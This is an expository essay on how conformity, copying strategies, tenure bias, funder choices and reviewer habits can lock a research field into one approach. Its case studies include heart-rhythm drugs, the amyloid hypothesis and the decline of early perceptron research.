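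Researchers may use a popular method even when they know it is worse. This can look like an information cascade from outside, but people in a cascade copy others because they think the others know something they don't. Weatherall and O'Connor give the example of Charles Maitland, a British physician who had overseen the inoculation of a child against smallpox in Turkey in the early eighteenth century. He knew that inoculation worked, but he hesitated to perform it in front of other British physicians. If this happens in a research field, an anonymous survey might show much more support for a neglected approach than the field's publications suggest.

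Conformity also weakens the case for sparse networks. One set of simulations used two tightly connected groups joined by a single link. With enough pressure to conform, the groups settled on different methods in 25 to 50% of runs. The person at the link could see that the other group's method was better, but she stayed with her own group's, so the better method did not spread. As with Zollman's effect, the damage was smaller when one method was clearly better.

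The wish to conform can also be useful. Weatherall and O'Connor describe another model of Zollman's, in which people start with mostly accurate private evidence but can share only their opinions. In this model, adopting the majority's opinion often helps because it pools the evidence behind many opinions. This benefit should matter less in science, where people can share the evidence itself.

### Copying what seems to work

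Researchers have a better reason to copy a colleague whose approach is getting better results. But in another set of simulations, reported in *Better than Best*, Wu (2023) found that copying the best approach may still be a mistake for the group. Each approach in the model consists of 20 choices with two options each, such as which question to ask or which tool to use, giving more than a million combinations. An approach's score depends on how well its choices work together. Researchers try to improve their approach by changing one choice at a time, and every few rounds they copy a neighbour. In one group of 100, everyone copied their best neighbour, while in the other, everyone copied a random neighbour who was doing better than they were.

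The group that copied the best approach led at first but usually finished behind. This can happen if, for example, three approaches score 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, and small changes can raise the middle one to 0.9 but the top one only to 0.75. If everyone copies the best approach, they all move to 0.7 and get stuck at 0.75. If people choose at random among better approaches, some at 0.5 will move to 0.6, and they may find the improvement to 0.9 before they next copy anyone.

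This result held in every setting Wu tried that gave people at least one round to work on their own between copying. It was less reliable when they copied every round, because they had too little time to develop what they had copied. The random copiers also did well in densely connected networks, where the other group did worse. Unfortunately, individuals have little reason to copy at random. In a mixed group, the people who copied the best scored higher early on and ended up with the same approach as everyone else, so they benefited from other people's exploration without giving anything up.

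Wu assumes that researchers can see how good an approach really is. Louis and Dubova (2026) dropped this assumption in *Nothing Deceives Like Success*. They ran 2,301 simulations, each with 20 to 200 scientists studying an artificial world where random noise surrounds patches of regular pattern. Each scientist's theory is a small neural network that learns to predict experimental results. Scientists whose theories are doing badly copy parts of other scientists' theories, and the simulations differ in how strongly scientists prefer to copy the theories that look most successful.

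A theory's perceived success is how well it fits the data its holder has already collected, while its actual success is how well it predicts a new sample from the part of the world that the holder's community studies. The scientists can see only perceived success, which they can raise by overfitting, or mistaking chance patterns in their own data for real ones. Theories generally looked better than they were, even when nobody copied anyone, and the gap between perceived and actual success grew with the complexity of the problem (a correlation of 0.82).

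In communities with a stronger preference for successful theories, average perceived success was higher (a correlation of 0.17), but average actual success was, if anything, slightly lower (−0.05). The effects on the worst and best theories were much larger and in opposite directions. The worst quarter improved (0.36), with a median error of 114% in the communities with the strongest preference, compared with 168% in those with none. The best quarter got worse (−0.57). Even in communities that had a strong preference and were good at recognising good theories, the median error in the best quarter was 88%, compared with 68% in communities with no preference.

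Part of this pattern follows almost automatically from copying, which makes people's theories more alike and so pulls both the best and the worst towards the middle. In communities that strongly preferred successful theories, members' predictions typically differed by about a quarter as much as in communities with a weak preference. Bad theories do less harm if people can ignore them, but losing the best ones is a serious problem if progress depends more on them than on the average theory, as Louis and Dubova argue it does in science.

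Louis and Dubova also used a computer search to find the social habits that maximised perceived success. The resulting settings combined a strong preference for successful theories with the largest neural networks available, which are the most prone to overfitting. Compared with randomly chosen settings, these ranked at the 81st percentile for perceived success but only the 32nd for actual success. A field that rewarded people for how well their theories fit existing data could drift toward similar habits without anyone noticing.

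How far this applies to real science is uncertain. The paper describes perceived success as an absolute error and actual success as a percentage error, so the size of the gap between them is hard to interpret, although the comparisons of actual error are unaffected. Everyone in a simulation copies in the same way, whereas Wu found that even a minority of explorers could help a group. The simulated scientists also judge theories only by their fit to data and can't notice, for example, that a theory conflicts with something else they know. Louis and Dubova accept that their results may have little application to real science, because the results depend on the structure of the world and on what scientists' theories can express, and nobody knows either precisely. The direction of the effect is more believable than its size, and the effect is most relevant to fields with complex problems and little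 data, which include many young fields.

Another simplification is that each scientist holds only one theory at a time. *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin, 2026) simulated researchers who held two theories of combustion, phlogiston and oxygen, and weighed one against the other. In one experiment, where the oxygen theory was right, half of the researchers measured the change in a burning substance's mass, which the two theories predicted differently. The other half measured only how much gas it absorbed, which the theories initially predicted alike. When researchers shared only what they thought each theory predicted, those who measured gas came to favour phlogiston. When they also shared how strongly they favoured each theory, both halves came to favour oxygen. Sharing conclusions can therefore help when some researchers have evidence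 that others lack.

### When senior scientists favour their own side

All of these models leave out the people who decide who gets to be a researcher. *Persistence of false paradigms in low-power sciences* (Akerlof and Michaillat, 2018) models a field with two paradigms. One describes the world better, but nobody knows which. Tenured scientists train students in their own paradigm, and a randomly chosen tenured scientist then decides whether each student gets tenure. Scientists never switch paradigms, so the better one spreads only if its students are more likely to get tenure.

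Suppose that unbiased evaluators would reject 40% of tenure candidates from the better paradigm and 50% from the worse one, whose research is weaker on average. The 50% rejection rate is the field's power, by analogy with the power of a statistical test to reject a false hypothesis. Since 60% of the better paradigm's candidates get tenure and only 50% of the worse one's do, the better paradigm always wins in the end, though lower power would make this take longer.

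If evaluators are biased by 20%, an evaluator from the worse paradigm is 1.2 times as likely as an unbiased one to accept a candidate from her own side, and 1.2 times as likely to reject one from the other. When nearly all evaluators belong to the worse paradigm, 60% of its candidates get tenure, compared with 52% of the better paradigm's. The worse paradigm therefore grows faster, even though its supporters are no more biased than their rivals.

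Which paradigm wins depends on whether the better one starts with more than a certain share of the tenured scientists:

threshold = ½ × [1 − (P − F) / (b × (1 − P + F))]

Here P is the field's power, F is the chance that an unbiased evaluator rejects a candidate from the better paradigm, and b is the bias. With P = 0.5, F = 0.4 and b = 0.2, the better paradigm dies out if its starting share is below a threshold of about 22%. Raising the power from 50% to about 57% would reduce the threshold to zero, and the better paradigm would then win from any starting share. But if the evidence hardly distinguishes the two paradigms, P is almost equal to F and the threshold is close to one half no matter how small the bias is, so whichever paradigm has the early majority wins.

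Akerlof and Michaillat illustrate the model with four historical cases, which vary in how well they fit lock-in. Copernicus published his theory that the Earth orbits the Sun in 1543, but it won few converts for almost a century, until Kepler's work on planetary orbits and Galileo's telescope provided much stronger tests. Astronomers before then may have doubted the theory only because the evidence was weak.

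Radical mastectomy, a debilitating operation for breast cancer, is a better example. In 1961, the surgeon George Crile published matched statistics suggesting that patients lived just as long after less invasive operations. In 1968, 86% of breast cancer operations in the United States were still radical mastectomies. A large randomised trial took more than ten years to begin, against fierce opposition from cancer surgeons, and its results confirmed Crile's in 1981. Surgeons earned promotion by performing the standard operation well, so evidence against it had little influence on who became senior. A field can therefore have low power even when good tests exist, if the people who decide on promotions don't use them.

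Four chosen cases can't show how often this happens, and the model leaves out some things that would help a minority with the better paradigm. Real scientists sometimes change their minds, and candidates can apply to departments where their own side is strong. But the main result held when Akerlof and Michaillat replaced single evaluators with committees, and even when they let the better paradigm's supporters train more students. The model also applies to hiring, grants and peer review, where the winners often go on to judge the next applicants. It takes the initial size of each side as given, so in a new field with weak tests, whatever determines who gets the first senior posts may also determine which paradigm wins.

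## How far do funders decide what a field studies?

The evidence suggests that funders have more power over which scientists get to stay in a field and teach than over what an established scientist works on. Money can help determine who gets a field's first senior posts. Funders can narrow a field by choosing its topics, or by choosing people who then train others. A funder with a stake in the answer can also support researchers whose methods already produce results it likes. Reviewers may reject unfamiliar ideas even when the funder would welcome them.

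### Paying scientists to change topic

The most direct way to steer a field is to offer money for a topic, as the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) does when it invites applications on subjects it has chosen. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used these invitations to study how scientists respond to funding and found that it takes a lot of money to make them change direction. According to figures from an earlier version of the paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), moving a scientist by one standard deviation, which Myers considered a small change, took four times the funds, or an extra $1 million a year. A summary from the American Economic Association, which published the study, adds that scientists were much more likely to respond if the topic was close to their existing work.

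This estimate is the best evidence against the idea that funders dictate what scientists study. At that price, getting 20 established researchers to change topic slightly would cost about $20 million a year. But the estimate comes from biomedicine, where changing topic can mean replacing equipment, staff and years of specialised knowledge. Students and newcomers have less to give up, so funders may find it easier to influence what a young field studies.

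High switching costs can contribute to lock-in by keeping scientists in the dominant approach after the evidence has turned against it. They also make it more important whom a funder supports initially. In Myers's study, targeted grants seemed to attract more productive scientists, which may more than make up for the extra cost.

A funder can support researchers who already study a convenient topic instead of paying others to switch to it. In *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018) give the example of Wilhelm Hueper, a cancer researcher who received support from the US tobacco industry. His evidence that asbestos causes lung cancer was sound, and it was also useful to companies that wanted to draw attention to causes other than smoking.

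### Who gets the first grant

In *The Matthew effect in science funding*, Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018) used Dutch data to test whether an early grant leads to later ones regardless of merit. The Dutch national science funder scores recent PhDs who apply for an early-career grant of up to €250,000, and funds everyone above a cut-off. Applicants one or two places above the cut-off are probably no better than those one or two places below it, so the grant itself should explain most of any later difference between them.

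| | Just above the line | Just below the line |
|---|---|---|
| Later applied for a mid-career grant | 59% | 40% |
| Won a mid-career grant | 26% | 10% |
| Full professor in 2018, 10 to 16 years later | 28% | 19% |

Eight years after the competition, the narrow winners had received about €180,000 more in later grants than the narrow losers, not counting the first grant. Publications and citations showed no jump at the funding cutoff, so better work doesn't seem to explain the gap. Part of the explanation is that losers were less likely to apply for further grants. Among those who applied for a mid-career grant, 44% of the earlier winners succeeded, compared with 25% of the losers. If the losers had applied as often as the winners and still succeeded 25% of the time, about 15% of all the losers would have won a mid-career grant, instead of 10%. On this rough calculation, discouragement accounts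 for nearly a third of the difference between the two groups' chances of winning one.

The effect may be much smaller elsewhere. Traag, Brady and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with 109,624 applications to six funders in Canada and Europe. Near the line between winning and losing, 20% of early winners got later funding, compared with 18% of losers, and there was about a 9% chance that the true difference was zero or negative. The clearest effect was again on who applied. In a statistical model of all applicants, an applicant of average quality had a 36% chance of applying again within five years after winning and a 29% chance after losing. Reviewers did not reliably give past winners higher scores. Most of these funders had no strict cut-off, which makes the comparison less reliable than the Dutch one, and the study did not track people who applied to a different funder.

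In the United Kingdom, *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* (2026) also found that early winners later raised more research income. Overall, they did no better on the other measures of academic output, although women who won gained more citations than women who didn't. Cumulative advantage in grants therefore looks real, but its size depends on the funder.

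None of these studies compared the winners' hypotheses with the losers'. Luck near the funding cutoff could help a dissenter as easily as a supporter of the dominant view. But if a panel slightly prefers one approach, more of that approach's supporters will end up just above the cutoff. They will then apply for further grants and become professors more often than those just below it, and so train more students. A small preference in the first few funding rounds could therefore shape a young field for decades.

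Lock-in depends more on funder concentration, the degree to which a field's money comes from one or a few decision-makers, than on how few researchers receive the money. A hundred small laboratories that rely on one foundation may all feel pressure to study the idea it favours, while three rich laboratories with different funders may still disagree. Figures on the concentration of funding usually measure how few researchers receive it. For example, *Individual Research Behaviors and Research Funding Acquisition Across Fields and Career Periods* (2026) cites an estimate that the top 1% of researchers get about 10% of NIH project grant money.

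Funding doesn't always become more concentrated among recipients when critics expect it to. *Field size as a predictor of “excellence”* (2025) mentions findings that contradicted such warnings about Germany's Excellence Initiative, which gave selected universities extra money. The effect of concentration on the diversity of research is also unclear. In *The effectiveness of Japanese public funding to generate emerging topics* (2023), life scientists with larger grants each produced more work on emerging topics, but they already had better records before the grants began. The same study cites evidence that early-career researchers in Japan did less novel work with competitive project grants than with block funding, which institutions receive without competing for each project. How a funder chooses recipients may therefore matter as much as how widely it spreads the money.

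### How reviewers score unfamiliar ideas

Most funders leave much of the choice of what to fund to expert reviewers. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues tested how reviewers treat new ideas by redesigning a real grant competition at a US medical school. They collected 150 research proposals on endocrine (hormone) disease and randomly assigned 15 to each of 142 reviewers, who gave a total of 2,130 scores from 1 to 10. Reviewers didn't know who had written the proposals or who else was scoring them.

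A librarian assigned standard subject keywords to each proposal, and the researchers measured its novelty by the share of its keyword pairs that had never appeared together in PubMed, a large database of biomedical papers. Scores rose with novelty at first, but the most novel fifth of proposals did clearly worse. A straight-line fit puts the most novel proposal 2.7 points below the least novel one, after adjusting for topic, length and the applicant's record. The fit exaggerates the penalty for moderately new ideas, because scores fell mainly among the most novel proposals. The estimate uses only the 689 scores for proposals from within the university, because the others lacked some information needed for the adjustment.

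Reviewers whose expertise was closest to a proposal scored it about one point lower than those whose expertise was furthest away, so they were not simply protecting their own specialities. Boudreau and colleagues think that specialists notice more flaws. If so, proposals from a dominant approach might face harsher reviews, because more specialists are available to judge them. By contrast, even a generous reviewer may misunderstand a proposal that combines subjects for the first time.

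Boudreau and colleagues could assign reviewers at random, but they could not randomize how novel the proposals were, so they could not rule out that the most novel ideas really are worse on average. Even if they are, a funder might want to support some of them, because a field can gain from keeping some people on a weaker method, as in Kitcher's example. Reviewers who score each proposal separately cannot recommend such a split. A funder that then supports the highest-scoring proposals may leave nobody working on the second-best approach, even if every reviewer judged every proposal accurately.

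### How honest researchers can produce a biased field

A funder with a stake in the answer can influence what a field studies without corrupting anyone. Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, describe how this happened with drugs for irregular heartbeats. Most heart attacks began with an irregular heartbeat, so cardiologists in the 1970s hoped that suppressing it would save lives, but they disagreed about how to test the drugs. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard measured deaths, which took years, while Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle measured heart rhythm, which took days or weeks.

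Drug companies funded researchers who measured heart rhythm. Morganroth held the same views before and after the companies hired him, but their support helped researchers like him publish prolifically, write textbooks and join government advisory panels. Measuring rhythm gradually became the default, even for researchers whom the companies didn't fund. When Winkle found signs of deadly side effects and began testing the companies' drugs more rigorously, they cancelled his contracts. In 1989, a large randomised trial found that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death, and estimates of the number of people they killed start in the tens of thousands.

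Holman and Bruner call this process industrial selection. In a hypothetical example, ten laboratories each test a drug on 100 patients a year. Without the drug, half of patients do well by either of two measures, survival or a steady heartbeat. Five laboratories measure survival and find that 45% of patients on the drug survive. The other five measure heartbeat and find that 55% of patients on the drug have a steady one. Across all 1,000 patients, the success rate is 50%, so the drug appears to make no difference.

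A company then pays for 100 extra patients a year at every laboratory that measures heartbeat. The overall success rate rises to 51.7%, and the drug now looks slightly helpful. Each laboratory still uses the method it believes in and publishes all its results.

The larger effect comes through training. Each year, one randomly chosen laboratory head retires. Her successor comes from one of the other nine laboratories, chosen with probability proportional to its number of patients, and keeps using the measure she learned there. The two measures would be equally likely to take over the field eventually without the company. With it, the heartbeat measure has about a 95% chance of taking over, after which every laboratory finds a 55% success rate for a drug that kills people.

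Holman and Bruner simulated a more realistic version with 20 researchers, which works like Zollman's model except that the researchers measure success in different ways. Company money made the group less likely to settle on the better treatment, and larger amounts had a greater effect. This did not happen when everyone used the same method, because the company had no favourable method to select. Even without a company, greater differences in method made mistakes more common, a drawback of diversity that Zollman's model leaves out.

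An independent funder can make the bias worse. In the ten-laboratory example, a public agency that rewarded the most productive laboratories would choose the ones the company already supports. If the agency paid for another 100 patients at each of them, the heartbeat measure's chance of taking over would rise to 99%. If the agency ignored company-funded work, all ten laboratories would look equally productive, and the same grant to each would lower the chance to 86%. Holman and Bruner found the same pattern in their simulations. In the real case, many researchers with company funding also had NIH grants.

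The simulations show that industrial selection is possible, but not how often it occurs. In the case of the heart drugs, the field eventually corrected itself, and company-funded researchers had leading roles in the decisive trial. Industrial selection would also spread a good method just as efficiently, so a funder's success in promoting an approach is not evidence that the approach is wrong. The important question is whether the funder chose the approach for its accuracy or for the answers it gave. A charity that sincerely believes a hypothesis could have the same effect as a drug company. The same question applies to the sugar industry's payments to nutrition scientists, US military money in early AI research and the main funders of AI safety research.

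Interested parties can also mislead outsiders without paying for any research. Weatherall and colleagues call one method "selective sharing", which means passing on only the genuine studies that favour one side. If a new treatment works 55% of the time and the old one 50%, about 26% of studies with ten patients will find that the new one works less than half the time. A company selling the old treatment could expect about five such results from twenty studies, and could send only those to policy makers. The share of misleading results falls to about 13% with 100 patients per study, and to below one in a thousand with 1,000.

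In the simulations, scientists often reached the right conclusion while policy makers became nearly certain of the wrong one. Policy makers did better when they listened to more scientists or when the studies were larger. A company that ran its own trials and published only the favourable ones did best by making each trial as small as possible. But the company in this model influences only policy makers, so it can't narrow the research. It could do that only if the people it misled had a say in what gets funded.

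### What happens when a leading scientist dies

Senior scientists might use their influence over grants and journals to keep rivals out. If so, outsiders should move in when a leader dies. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin tested this prediction in biomedical research in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019). They identified 452 eminent scientists who had died while still active, and compared 3,076 subfields where they had worked with 31,142 similar subfields whose eminent scientists had not died.

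After a star scientist died, their former collaborators published about 21% fewer papers in the subfield than they otherwise would have, while other scientists published about 9% more. NIH grants followed a similar pattern. Most of the growth came from scientists who had done little or no work in the subfield before. It was much stronger among important papers, and the number that ended up in the top 1% by citations rose by about 38%. The newcomers worked on the subfield's central topics but drew mainly on research from outside it.

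Few of the stars directly controlled funding. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 sat on the NIH panels that evaluate grant applications, and another three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues therefore think that outsiders mostly stayed away because they did not want to challenge a famous scientist, rather than because the stars kept them out. The increase in outsiders was concentrated in subfields that had lost an especially accomplished star. Control of resources may still have played some part, since fewer outsiders arrived where the star's close collaborators could limit access to funding or journals. This is only a correlation, because those subfields may have differed in other ways.

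The 9% increase also suggests that most of the outsiders' work would have happened anyway. The new papers did not generally overturn the subfield's assumptions, so the stars had not been holding back a major change in ideas. But the study can't rule out a broader bias in funding. Researchers in both groups of subfields depended heavily on the NIH, so comparing them would not reveal an idea that the NIH discouraged everywhere.

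### Amyloid and Alzheimer's disease

The amyloid hypothesis is that a build-up of beta amyloid in the brain sets off Alzheimer's disease. It has guided most attempts to develop a treatment since the 1990s, and critics often describe it as locked in. In 2019, the journalist Sharon Begley interviewed more than two dozen scientists for the medical news site STAT. Those with other theories described years of rejected grants and papers, and blamed reviewers committed to amyloid.

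Their accounts are consistent with cautious reviewers and with panels dominated by one side. However, an applicant can't easily tell whether a rejection was unfair. Boudreau and colleagues put the NIH's acceptance rate at less than one in six, so many amyloid researchers must have had rejections too. A fairer test would compare how often amyloid proposals and rival proposals of similar quality won funding. Even that comparison would miss people who gave up, as many of the Dutch applicants did, or who never applied because they expected to lose.

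The strongest evidence for the hypothesis came from drugs that remove amyloid. In a trial of 1,795 people with early Alzheimer's, those who received the antibody lecanemab worsened by 1.21 points on an 18-point scale over 18 months, compared with 1.66 points for those on a placebo. The lecanemab group declined 27% less, but the difference is less than half a point, and doctors disagree about whether patients would notice it. The drug can also cause swelling and bleeding in the brain. US regulators gave it full approval in 2023 and approved a similar antibody, donanemab, in 2024.

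These results are good evidence that the hypothesis the field pursued for decades is at least partly right. But the benefit was modest, as would be expected if amyloid is only one of several causes, or if it is the main cause and treatment started too late. The results also don't show what rival approaches would have achieved with the same money. Amyloid may therefore have deserved to be the leading hypothesis, and its rivals may still have deserved more support than they got.

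## Did funding and a famous book end early neural network research?

Nobody knows what the rivals of the amyloid hypothesis would have achieved with more money. Early artificial intelligence (AI) is a better test case because most AI researchers had dismissed neural networks by the early 1970s, yet today's leading AI systems are neural networks. Two of the three main American groups working on them had already given up by 1969, largely because they couldn't train more complex networks. The standard story, which the Open University repeats, is that a book published that year exposed the weaknesses of neural networks and ended their funding. The book and the lack of funding probably did more to keep researchers from returning to neural networks than to drive them away.

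### Rules or training

Symbolic AI treats thinking as manipulating symbols according to rules, which programmers write down. An early success was the Logic Theorist, a 1956 program by Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw. It proved theorems in formal logic, using rules of thumb to choose which steps to try.

A neural network consists of many simple units, loosely modelled on nerve cells, which send one another signals through connections whose strengths are called weights. Researchers show the network examples and adjust the weights until it gives the right answers, instead of writing rules for it. The best-known early network was the perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt developed in the late 1950s with money from the US Office of Naval Research (ONR). *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) describes Rosenblatt's Mark 1 machine, which had a grid of 400 sensors,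 512 "association units" that each received signals from up to 40 sensors, and eight output units. Training changed only the weights between the association units and the output units.

An output unit adds up the weights of its active inputs and switches on if the total is above a threshold. In a simple version of the learning rule, nothing changes when the answer is right. If the unit stays off when it should be on, the weight of each active input goes up by 1 and the threshold goes down by 1. If it switches on when it should be off, the changes are reversed.

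Suppose a unit with two inputs has to learn "or", which means switching on if at least one input is on. The weights and the threshold start at zero, and the trainer cycles through the inputs (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The unit first fails on (1, 0), so the first weight rises to 1 and the threshold falls to −1. The unit now comes on even when both inputs are off, so the next correction raises the threshold back to 0. After four corrections, both weights are 1, the threshold is 0, and all the answers are right. Rosenblatt proved that this kind of training always succeeds after a finite number of corrections if some setting of the weights solves the problem.

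For some problems, no such setting exists. The simplest is "exclusive-or", in which the unit should come on if exactly one input is on. Call the weights a and b and the threshold t. The unit has to satisfy four conditions:

| Inputs | Required output | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | Off | 0 ≤ t |
| 1, 0 | On | a > t |
| 0, 1 | On | b > t |
| 1, 1 | Off | a + b ≤ t |

Adding the second and third conditions gives a + b > 2t. The first condition requires t to be zero or more, so 2t is at least t, and a + b is greater than t. That contradicts the fourth condition, so no single threshold unit can compute exclusive-or.

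One extra unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. It has a threshold of 1.5 and two input weights of 1, so it comes on only when both inputs are on, and it connects to the output unit with a weight of −2. The output unit also receives both inputs directly, with weights of 1, and has a threshold of 0.5. For the inputs (1, 1), its total is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, so it stays off. The network also gives the right output for the other three input pairs. A person can easily choose these weights by hand, but in the 1960s nobody had a reliable way for a network with several layers of adjustable weights to learn them.

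### What Minsky and Papert proved

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), analysed the perceptron in *Perceptrons* (1969). They assumed that each association unit received input from only a small part of the image, because the machine was meant to combine many simple local observations. They then asked what a single layer of adjustable weights could compute from those observations.

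One problem Minsky and Papert studied was parity, or whether the number of active points in an image is odd. Exclusive-or is parity for two points. They proved that a perceptron can compute parity only if at least one association unit receives input from every point in the image. Another problem was whether a figure is connected, meaning all in one piece. For this problem, the number of points a unit must receive input from grows with the image and reaches many hundreds on a 100 by 100 grid.

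A simpler version of the connectedness proof works much like the one for exclusive-or. It starts with a figure in two pieces that is too long for any association unit to receive input from both ends. A change at either end alone would join the pieces, but both changes together would leave two pieces again. If the perceptron classifies the first three figures correctly, each change on its own must raise the output unit's total above the threshold. Both changes together must then raise it even further, so the perceptron wrongly classifies the last figure as connected.

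These theorems are correct, and Minsky and Papert pointed out that short programs on ordinary computers could solve both problems. David Block, a mathematician who had worked with Rosenblatt, replied that people can't see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots either. That is a fair defence of the perceptron as a model of human vision, but a weaker defence of it as a machine meant to solve any problem. Block argued more convincingly that perceptron researchers had always regarded the single-layer machine as a first step.

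Minsky and Papert proved nothing comparable about networks with several trainable layers. They offered only "our intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile" and called testing that judgement an important research problem.

Researchers in the field already knew the limits of a single layer. In a 1961 review, J. K. Hawkins used exclusive-or as an example of what a single layer can't do. He noted that more layers would remove the limit but that nobody had a general method for training them. Rosenblatt's 1962 book listed 15 unsolved problems, and one of the two he found most baffling was how to separate a figure from its background, which is closely related to connectedness.

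### Leaving before the book came out

By the time *Perceptrons* appeared, the other two main groups had moved on to other work. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford University had tried hard to train networks with more than one adjustable layer. In 1962, Widrow reported a procedure that seemed to work in experiments on a small network, but the group never found a general rule. He told Olazaran in an interview that this failure was the main reason he stopped. By about 1966, he was using the learning rule he had developed for neural networks to make antennas that could tune out interference. Engineers later used the same rule in modems and to cancel echoes on telephone lines.

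The Minos neural network team at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) also failed to train a second layer. With money running out, they switched to symbolic AI around 1965 or 1966. They hired one of Minsky's former students to teach them LISP, the main programming language of symbolic AI, and began work on a mobile robot called Shakey.

These accounts come from interviews conducted more than 20 years later, when neural networks were fashionable again. The interviewees may have remembered their reasons for leaving as more technical than they were. But the technical difficulty was well known at the time. Nils Nilsson, a member of the SRI group, wrote in 1965 that no efficient procedure existed for fully training a layered machine.

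The book can't have caused departures that came before it, but its arguments may have contributed. Minsky and Rosenblatt had debated them at conferences since the late 1950s, and Minsky had also advised SRI. In 1981, Minsky told an interviewer that the book, once published, had stopped papers on perceptrons, and that ten years had passed without another significant one.

Rosenblatt continued his research, but he couldn't raise the money he wanted for large machines. His last big project was Tobermory, a perceptron meant to see, hear and speak. He died in a boating accident in 1971.

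### Where the money went

At first, neither symbolic AI nor neural network research had much money. The Rockefeller Foundation granted $7,500 for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, where AI got its name, according to the National Academies' *Developments in Artificial Intelligence*. ONR and the Air Force then supported symbolic AI modestly, and ONR also paid for the perceptron.

The Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) changed the scale of AI research after it set up a computing office in 1962. It concentrated its support on MIT, the Carnegie Institute of Technology and Stanford, and later added SRI. MIT's Project MAC had about $2.3 million a year and spent roughly a third of it on AI. Newell said that nothing like ARPA's support had been "in our wildest imaginings".

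Marvin Denicoff, who worked at ONR, told Olazaran that its funding in the 1960s was at the level of $40,000 or $50,000, while ARPA could provide hundreds of thousands or even millions. If Denicoff meant the size of a typical grant, MIT's AI work under Project MAC received about 15 times as much. Rosenblatt may have received more than a typical ONR grant for a while. At a memorial in 1971, a colleague at Cornell University recalled that Rosenblatt had received hundreds of thousands of dollars a year a few years earlier, though he was also studying memory in rats, so some of the money may not have gone to perceptrons.

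ARPA had reasons to prefer symbolic AI. J. C. R. Licklider, who ran its computing office, wanted better military command systems. Symbolic programs had produced impressive early results and ran on the digital computers his office was already developing. Technology's Stories also credits Simon and Newell's bold predictions with attracting ARPA's attention, but hype can't explain why ARPA chose symbolic AI, because the perceptron was hyped too. In 1958, the *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected the machine to walk, talk and be conscious of its own existence.

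Rosenblatt's failure to raise more money doesn't prove funders treated him unfairly. Marshall Yovits, who had managed his ONR grant and defended him against critics at MIT, thought a large perceptron would have been pointless with the technology of the time. Denicoff said Rosenblatt had failed to attract more money well before the book came out. He thought this was because Rosenblatt wasn't promising a large practical benefit, and he doubted that more money would necessarily have led to more progress.

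Competition for money influenced the book. Minsky told Olazaran that neural network researchers were trying to get money for bigger machines without making progress, and that this was when he and Papert began working out what the machines could do. Papert later admitted that some hostility went into the work, and that he and Minsky were partly motivated by a belief that neural network research was wasting funds.

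SRI provides the clearest example of a funder's influence. Charles Rosen, who led the group, said that selling the robot project to ARPA took a year and a half to two years. Some of the people he had to persuade disliked perceptrons, which he and his colleagues were known for working on. The group's members already wanted to abandon neural networks, so ARPA didn't have to pay them to do it. But once they had ARPA money for symbolic AI, they had little reason to return to a subject their funder disliked.

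ARPA's larger influence was probably on students. Enrolment grew rapidly at the centres it supported, and those centres trained many of the people who later taught AI. In *Between the Booms*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh found that neural networks had vanished from AI textbooks by the 1980s. Akerlof and Michaillat's model predicts roughly this outcome when one side controls most of the senior posts, but the prediction depends on evaluators being biased. Teachers with an accurate view of neural networks' problems would also have left the subject out.

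### The cuts of the 1970s

Funding cuts came too late to explain why Widrow and SRI left. The Mansfield Amendment, which the US Congress passed in 1969, restricted the Pentagon to research with a direct military use. Rosenblatt's colleague at Cornell blamed it for the loss of most of his remaining grants. But the amendment also put pressure on symbolic AI, because ARPA had to justify all its AI programmes by their military value.

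In Britain, the Science Research Council asked the mathematician James Lighthill to review AI. In *Artificial Intelligence*, he presented his 1973 report as a lay person's view after two months of reading and discussion. The Council may have influenced the result. According to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025), research by the historian Jon Agar shows that the Council gave Lighthill quite a strong steer about what it expected. Lighthill approved of factory automation and of using computers to study the brain, but he dismissed research on AI for its own sake and was especially critical of robotics.

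Lighthill's report is a poor explanation for the decline of neural networks. Olazaran points out that its brain research category included work much like neural network research, and that it got as much attention as symbolic AI. Lighthill thought such work could succeed if it stayed close to psychology and neurobiology. Robotics groups were the main losers. In the United States, the report led the Pentagon to set up a panel to assess ARPA's AI programme. The panel raised some of the same questions, and ARPA then moved money out of robotics, which hurt SRI.

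AI as a whole didn't collapse in the 1970s either. ARPA's payments to MIT, Stanford and Carnegie hardly fell. Haigh notes in lecture slides that the AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978. Symbolic AI was still growing after the cuts, while neural network research had already been declining before they were made.

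### Was the defeat technical or social?

The sociologist Mikel Olazaran gives the best-known alternative to the standard story in *A Sociological-Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996). He argues that because symbolic AI had become established, with its own funding and authority, people came to see Minsky and Papert's work as proof that neural networks were hopeless. Their theorems covered only one layer of adjustable weights, so they could not justify that conclusion. Papert acknowledged in 1988 that the field had treated the book as proof that neural networks were universally bad, though he said more than half of it was about what perceptrons could do.

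A 1976 paper by Newell and Simon shows how this could reinforce itself. They counted the absence of specific competing hypotheses as part of the evidence for the symbolic approach. But that absence was weak evidence if the alternatives were missing partly because so few people were paid to develop them.

Olazaran goes too far in his thesis, however, when he says that technical superiority is only a result of a controversy ending and so cannot cause it to end. This assumption rules out a warranted consensus before looking at the evidence. His own interviews suggest a more ordinary explanation, which is that capable people worked on a hard problem for years, got stuck and moved to something that was working.

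Slow hardware is another explanation, but it can't account for the lack of a training method. The network that computes exclusive-or has five weights and two thresholds, and a 1960s computer could easily have run experiments on networks that size. Hardware mattered more for practical use, since neural networks need a lot of computation and data to do anything commercially valuable. Better computers would have made the approach more attractive, but progress on training also needed people willing to keep looking for a method.

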